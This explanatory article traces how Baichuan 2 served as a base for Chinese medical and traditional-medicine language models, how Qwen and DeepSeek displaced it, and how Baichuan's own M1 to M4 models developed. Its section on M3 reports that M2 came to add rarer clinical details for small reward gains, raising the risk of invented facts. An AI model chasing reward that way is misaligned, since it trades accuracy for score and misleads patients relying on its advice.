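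Human judgments suggest that the overlap scores overstate PediatricsGPT-13B's performance. Three doctors compared pairs of answers for professionalism, factual accuracy and safety. They preferred PediatricsGPT-13B to the other medical models, including HuatuoGPT-II, but it did less well against ChatGPT. On treatment advice, where its ROUGE-L score was five points higher than ChatGPT's, the doctors chose its answer 38 percent of the time, while GPT-4 chose it 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 also favored it more than the doctors did on the other two tasks and on two general medical tests.

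The team retrained the model without each main component in turn. Leaving out continued pre-training lowered the doctors' preference for the model over ChatGPT by five to seven percentage points on every test. Using a single set of LoRA matrices or a standard form of preference training in place of the more novel methods changed that preference by at most three points, which could easily be chance with 300 examples per test. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the medical material and ordinary training on it.

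### Later models built on Baichuan 2-7B-Chat

TCMChat also came from Baichuan 2, but its makers started with the 7B chat model and used both further pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the modernization of traditional Chinese medicine through artificial intelligence*, say its data covered six kinds of task, including reading comprehension, case diagnosis and recommending herbs or formulas. They call its performance excellent but give no scores. They mention it alongside MedChatZH and another TCM model, Lingdan.

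Researchers were still fine-tuning Baichuan 2-7B-Chat in early 2025. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it alongside two newer models, based on ChatGLM-4 and Llama 3, in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, such as smoking. The team, mostly at Peking University, had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in this style and trained all three models on them with LoRA.

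By then Baichuan 2 was well behind the ChatGLM-4 model on C-Eval, a general Chinese examination, where its 7B chat model scored 54.4 against 75.6. The gap was much smaller on the counselling task after fine-tuning, which raised Baichuan's BLEU score from 2.1 to 5.8 out of 100 and ChatGLM's from 1.8 to 6.5. Two trained raters assessed ten conversations with each model. They gave the Baichuan version the lowest marks for partnership with the client, but it had the highest proportion of complex reflections, in which a counsellor adds meaning to what the client has said. Neither result is firm with so few conversations. Still, an old base model seems to have been adequate for a narrow task like this.

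### Uses outside medicine

Baichuan 2's legal test results gave some reason to consider it for legal work. On multiple-choice questions from China's national judicial examination, Yang and colleagues report scores of 47.4 for the 13B base model, 42.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 59.3 for GPT-4. XVERSE-13B scored 46.4, so Baichuan 2's lead over other Chinese models was no larger in law than in medicine. Baichuan2-Sum, a non-medical model derived from Baichuan 2, summarises dialogues.

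### What became of the safety training

Baichuan put considerable effort into making its own chat models refuse harmful requests. Ten specialists with experience of internet security guided a team of 50 contractors, who attacked an early version of the model and produced 200,000 attack prompts. The company used these to create training responses, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were both helpful and harmless. It tested the results on 70,000 prompts in seven categories, of which the table shows two:

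| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Physical health | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2-13B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 78.2% | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| ChatGLM 2-6B | 61.8% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 53.4% | 100.0% | 92.3% |

Almost all of Baichuan's lead over LLaMA 2 comes from sensitive topics. Across the other six categories, the two 13B models are less than half a point apart. The test is also of little use for judging medical models, because it checked for harmful responses rather than correct medical advice, and every model in Baichuan's comparison scored at least 99.6 percent on physical health.

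The Base versions of Baichuan 2 did not go through this safety training. They would have benefited from Baichuan's filtering of violent, pornographic and hateful material from the pre-training text, but filtering does not teach a model to refuse a dangerous request. PediatricsGPT and HuatuoGPT-II both started from Base versions. Models built on the first generation of Baichuan could not have inherited Baichuan 2's safety training.

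These models' developers took smaller safety measures. The PediatricsGPT team wrote 200 malicious or misleading instructions, paired with refusals that explained why, and said these made the model more secure, but its retraining experiments did not test their effect separately. Bao and colleagues added 33,000 general examples, including conversations from a "Harmless" category, mainly to keep the model from losing general ability. Tan and colleagues removed personal information from their data and warned users to have a person verify the model's output.

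Luo and colleagues give the clearest measurement of errors. Reviewers found inappropriate or wrong content in 68 percent of the unmodified Baichuan-13B's answers and in 25 percent of ChatZOC's. ChatZOC's rate is about the same as GPT-4's, but it is still high for a system advising patients.

LLM-doctor, TCMChat and the counselling model started from chat versions with Baichuan's safety training, but it is uncertain how much of that training's effect remained. Wang and colleagues measured the quality of LLM-doctor's consultations, and Hu and colleagues measured counselling skill, but neither evaluation measured how often the model refused harmful requests. TCMChat may have lost more of the effect than the other two because of its further pre-training.

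LLM-doctor's trial, with 1,000 people who said they were ill, came closest to clinical use. The other tests used written questions, past hospital reports or simulated patients, and in the counselling study two researchers played the clients. Hu and colleagues describe their models as early-stage tools to support human counsellors, and call for trials in real counselling before anyone relies on them.

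## How Qwen and DeepSeek replaced Baichuan 2

By 2025, most new language models for traditional Chinese medicine came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, or from the models of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice*, list 24 models that researchers have applied to TCM, with their dates and bases. Grouped by family, the bases are as follows:

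| Base family | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Chinese adaptations of it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baichuan | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The Qwen column for 2025 includes DoPI, whose main component is an earlier Qwen-based model called Sunsimiao. The DeepSeek figure includes TianHui, which started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

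The samples are small and come from one field. Baichuan's fall from three of seven models to one of ten could easily be chance. If the bases were randomly reshuffled among the 17 models from 2024 and 2025, a fall at least that large would occur about one time in six. The rise of Qwen and DeepSeek, from none of seven in 2023 to seven of ten in 2025, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the entries are also doubtful. Li and colleagues list BLOOMZ as the base of the first HuatuoGPT, but *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* describes HuatuoGPT-7B as fine-tuned from Baichuan-7B. The two papers may describe different versions. MedChatZH appears under March 2024, although its team had posted the paper in September 2023. If HuatuoGPT is counted under Baichuan and MedChatZH is moved to 2023, Baichuan is the base of three of eight models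 in 2023 and two of six in 2024, and the apparent peak in 2024 disappears.

Tianyi is the only model listed for 2025 with a Baichuan base, and that base is uncertain. Li and colleagues list it as a Baichuan 2 model with 7.6 billion parameters. The abstract of *Tianyi* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same size but doesn't name a base. Baichuan 2-7B has about 7.5 billion parameters, while Featherless AI's *BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B* gives 7.6 billion for a TCM model made from Qwen2.5-7B. The size therefore fits Qwen slightly better, but a difference of 0.1 billion is too small to be conclusive. If Tianyi was made from Qwen, the list has no Baichuan models for 2025. Excluding first-generation Baichuan, Baichuan 2 is the base of three of the 24 models, or four with Tianyi.

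The dates in the table also lag behind the choice of base model, because teams choose a base months before they publish and some keep an old one for a long time. XuanHuGPT, listed under November 2025, uses ChatGLM2-6B, which was already available when Baichuan 2 came out. So researchers probably began turning away from Baichuan 2 earlier than the table suggests.

### One group's changes of base

Baichuan had released no model larger than 13B, so the Shenzhen group behind HuatuoGPT-II built its 34B version on Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI (project page, *HuatuoGPT2*, 2023). The group announced all three sizes of HuatuoGPT-II on 21 November 2023, eleven weeks after the release of Baichuan 2.

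A year later the group was working on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents an 8B and a 70B model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical examinations. They removed questions that were short, ambiguous or answered correctly by all three of the small models they tested, and rewrote the rest as about 40,000 open-ended questions with a single correct answer.

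For half of these questions, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and a second GPT-4o prompt checked the result. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4o had to backtrack, try a new path, verify its steps or correct them, until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The researchers rewrote each successful search as one continuous train of thought and fine-tuned Llama on it. They used the other half for reinforcement learning, with the reward

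r = r′ − β · KL

Here r′ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response without any reasoning. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its fine-tuned version, and β, set to 0.03, scales the penalty for that drift.

The original Llama 8B model averaged 55.4 across seven sets of medical and biological questions. Fine-tuning raised this to 59.8 and reinforcement learning to 63.9. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0 without any medical training, so Llama's starting score doesn't explain why it was chosen. But the training questions and tests were in English, so Llama wasn't held back by the weakness in Chinese that had once made Baichuan a more attractive base.

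For traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), the group used Qwen. *ShizhenGPT* (2025) describes a model that takes images, sound, smell and pulse signals as well as text, because TCM practitioners examine the tongue, listen to the patient and feel the pulse. Li and colleagues report that it was built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Separate encoders process the images and signals, and an adapter network converts their output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Baichuan 2 handled only text and had no 32B version.

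### Baichuan's own medical models

Baichuan went through a similar change. It trained its first medical model, M1, from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as it used for Baichuan 2, and released the weights of a 14B version in early 2025. At least one outside group, iheallab, has fine-tuned M1 into a clinical reasoning model, *Clin-REACT-14B*.

According to a March 2025 headline on *百川智能*, the Chinese technology site DoNews' page of Baichuan news, the company was giving up its services for businesses to concentrate on medicine and had stopped training new general models. Its next medical model, M2, came out that August and used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as its base.

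| Baichuan's medical model | Released | Base | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Early 2025 | None, trained from scratch | Public for the 14B version |
| M2 | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Public |
| M3 | January 2026 | Qwen3 | Public |
| M3 Plus | January 2026 | M3 | Offered through an API |
| M4 | June 2026 | Not named in its technical report | None linked in the report |

To make M2, Baichuan added medical training to Qwen and then used reinforcement learning on simulated consultations. One system played patients based on real, anonymised records, and another wrote criteria for judging the responses. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives the scoring rule for M3, which follows the same approach. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. A language model decides whether the response meets the criterion (aᵢ = 1) or not (aᵢ = 0), and the reward is

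R = (Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ negative wᵢ) / Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose a response can earn 8 points for asking about fever and 5 for asking about allergies, and lose 7 for recommending an unsafe drug. A response that asks only about fever gets (8 + 7)/20, or 0.75. One that asks both questions but recommends the drug gets (13 − 7 + 7)/20, or 0.65. Adding 7 and dividing by the 20-point range keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so rewards can be compared across cases with different numbers of criteria.

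M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, according to Baichuan. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6, Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B 55.2 and DeepSeek-R1 53.6. The result is strong for a 32B model, but HealthBench grades responses against weighted criteria, much as M2's training did. Baichuan gives no HealthBench score for Qwen2.5-32B, so it is unclear how much M2's medical training contributed.

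M2 appealed partly because it was cheap to deploy. A compressed version could run on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. TMTPost put the cost of deployment at about $1,400, roughly 1/57 that of a two-server setup for DeepSeek-R1. A hospital could also keep patient data on its own machines, which was the reason the Guangzhou eye centre had given for building ChatZOC on the first-generation Baichuan-13B.

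M2 was rewarded for meeting long lists of criteria. As it came to meet the common ones, it began adding rarer clinical details for small gains in reward, which increased the risk of invented facts. For M3, Baichuan added a second check that breaks each response into separate factual claims and searches medical sources for evidence about each one. Searching for thousands of claims per training step would have been too slow, so the system reuses stored verdicts for claims with the same or a similar meaning. This cut searches by about 85 percent but introduced mistakes, since two claims that differ only in the dose of a drug can look alike.

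M3 Plus adds links from each medical conclusion to the relevant paragraph of a research paper, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026). M4 is even less like a single downloadable model. *Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with patient records, literature search and image analysis, for use under a doctor's supervision. In Baichuan's tests, M4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on the hardest part of HealthBench.

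By the end of November 2026, M4 was running at the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan on a medical AI platform for Shandong province, according to 钛媒体's *百川M4接入山东省级医疗AI平台完成私有化部署* (2026). Baichuan therefore kept a place in Chinese medical AI after others had largely stopped building on its general models. But an outside group can't build on M4 the way the Shenzhen group built on Baichuan 2 unless Baichuan releases the weights.

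### Why researchers changed

The simplest explanation is that Qwen's newer models were better. *TianHui* (2025) tested this by comparing eight general models, including the 7B and 13B chat versions of Baichuan 2, before training its own TCM model. It reports that models with 13 or 14 billion parameters did clearly better than those with 7 or 8 billion, and that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did best. DeepSeek had made that model by training a Qwen model on answers from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The test doesn't show which of the eight would have improved most with TCM training, but some teams, such as PediatricsGPT's, chose Baichuan 2 without making such a comparison.

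Baichuan 2 was also about two years old by then. Alibaba had since released Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, while Baichuan seems to have stopped releasing the weights of its main general models. DoNews ran headlines about a version of Baichuan 2 for long documents in October 2023, paid access to Baichuan 2-Turbo that December, and Baichuan 4 with an assistant app in May 2024. None of these mentions downloadable weights, although DoNews called the first-generation models, Baichuan 2 and M3 open source in its headlines. Headlines are thin evidence, but researchers who liked Baichuan 2 apparently had no obvious successor to download until M1.

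Age can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen was already competitive in 2023, when Qwen-14B-Chat nearly matched HuatuoGPT-II 13B on examinations without any medical training. Some groups may have chosen Baichuan 2 because it was familiar or had been used in earlier medical work, and switched only when the difference became obvious.

The range of sizes probably mattered too. The Shenzhen group's use of Yi-34B is direct evidence that 13 billion parameters had become too few for some researchers. Qwen2.5 let the same group make 7B and 32B versions of ShizhenGPT from one family, and BianCang used both 7B and 14B Qwen models. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Beihang University and several partners, presents ZhiMingTang, which uses the full DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model of a size few university laboratories could train.

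Licensing is a weaker explanation for the number of TCM models, since Baichuan 2 was free for academic research and most of the listed models came from universities. It would have mattered more to companies, because a software company that wanted to sell a product based on Baichuan 2 couldn't qualify for permission. Baichuan released M2, made from Alibaba's weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without an application.

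DeepSeek-R1 came too late to have started the move away from Baichuan 2. *Sunsimiao* and *BianCang*, both based on Qwen, date from July and November 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Only two of the ten models from 2025, TianHui and ZhiMingTang, use R1 or a model trained on its answers. The third DeepSeek entry, TCM-DS, uses the older DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which is not a reasoning model.

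R1 changed which Chinese models attracted attention. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested widely used models in two periods. Its Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023, and only DeepSeek in 2025. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested five models "widely used in China" on the pharmacist examination, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao but not Baichuan. Both studies chose models that people use directly, so their choices are weak evidence of which weights developers prefer to train.

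Western models had also improved, but some still had problems with Chinese. Hu and colleagues avoided the original Llama 3 for their counselling study because it often answered Chinese prompts in English, and instead used a version that others had adapted. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 models on 38,279 questions from Chinese TCM licensing examinations. A Western model with 12 billion parameters got 39.6 percent right, while a model one eighth the size that was pre-trained on Chinese got 60.8 percent. Other Chinese models now provide the advantage that Baichuan 2 once had over LLaMA.

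### General models against specialist ones

Better general models also raise the question of whether small specialist models are worth making, whatever their base. *TCMD* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested general and medical models on questions collected from TCM examinations. The general models did better than those trained specifically for TCM, according to the review *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The review also describes a separate test with 31,197 questions, on which general models scored slightly higher than Chinese medical ones and every model scored below 60 percent.

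Han and colleagues suggest that the specialist models may have had poor training data or learned it too narrowly. Another possibility is that many had older or smaller bases than the general models they were compared with. A hospital can use such a test to choose a model, but the test doesn't show whether the specialist training helped. To find that out, researchers have to compare a model with its own base, as Chen and colleagues did for HuatuoGPT-o1, where the extra training added 8.5 points. Yu and colleagues also introduced randomness into the test and found that models answered inconsistently, so small differences in score may not mean much.

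M2 beat a general Qwen model seven times its size on HealthBench, which is some evidence for specialist training. But the advantage may not last, because developers who spend weeks preparing data and training a medical model must also compete with the next general release, and may need to repeat the training on a newer base.

Examination scores also leave out much of what a specialist model is for. In Huang and colleagues' test, nine models beat the majority vote of licensed TCM practitioners, which scored 64.9 percent, and the best model scored 86.7 percent. Yet the questions that practitioners found difficult were no harder for the models, and on 8.4 percent of all questions the practitioners were right and the best model was wrong. A model can therefore score much higher overall and still make mistakes that a practitioner would catch.

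### What the download figures can show

Baichuan 2 was still being downloaded, though perhaps only by automated systems, long after most new TCM models had moved to other bases. In July 2026, the page for Baichuan 2-7B-Chat on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing model weights, showed 35,714 downloads in the previous month. In August 2026, the page for M2, a much newer and more capable medical model, showed 1,369.

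Baichuan 2 did not necessarily have 26 times as many users, because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the model every day can count many times, while a hospital that downloads it once and uses it for a year counts once. Some of the downloads probably came from researchers who wanted an old model for comparison. M2's lower figure may partly reflect its size, and it excludes downloads of compressed copies from other pages. Chinese users can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform Wisemodel, where the Shenzhen group put HuatuoGPT-II in January 2024.

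Download counts also do not show whether anyone trained the model further. The number of derived models would be a better measure of a base's use, but it includes abandoned experiments as well as serious medical models, and it misses models whose developers do not name the base.
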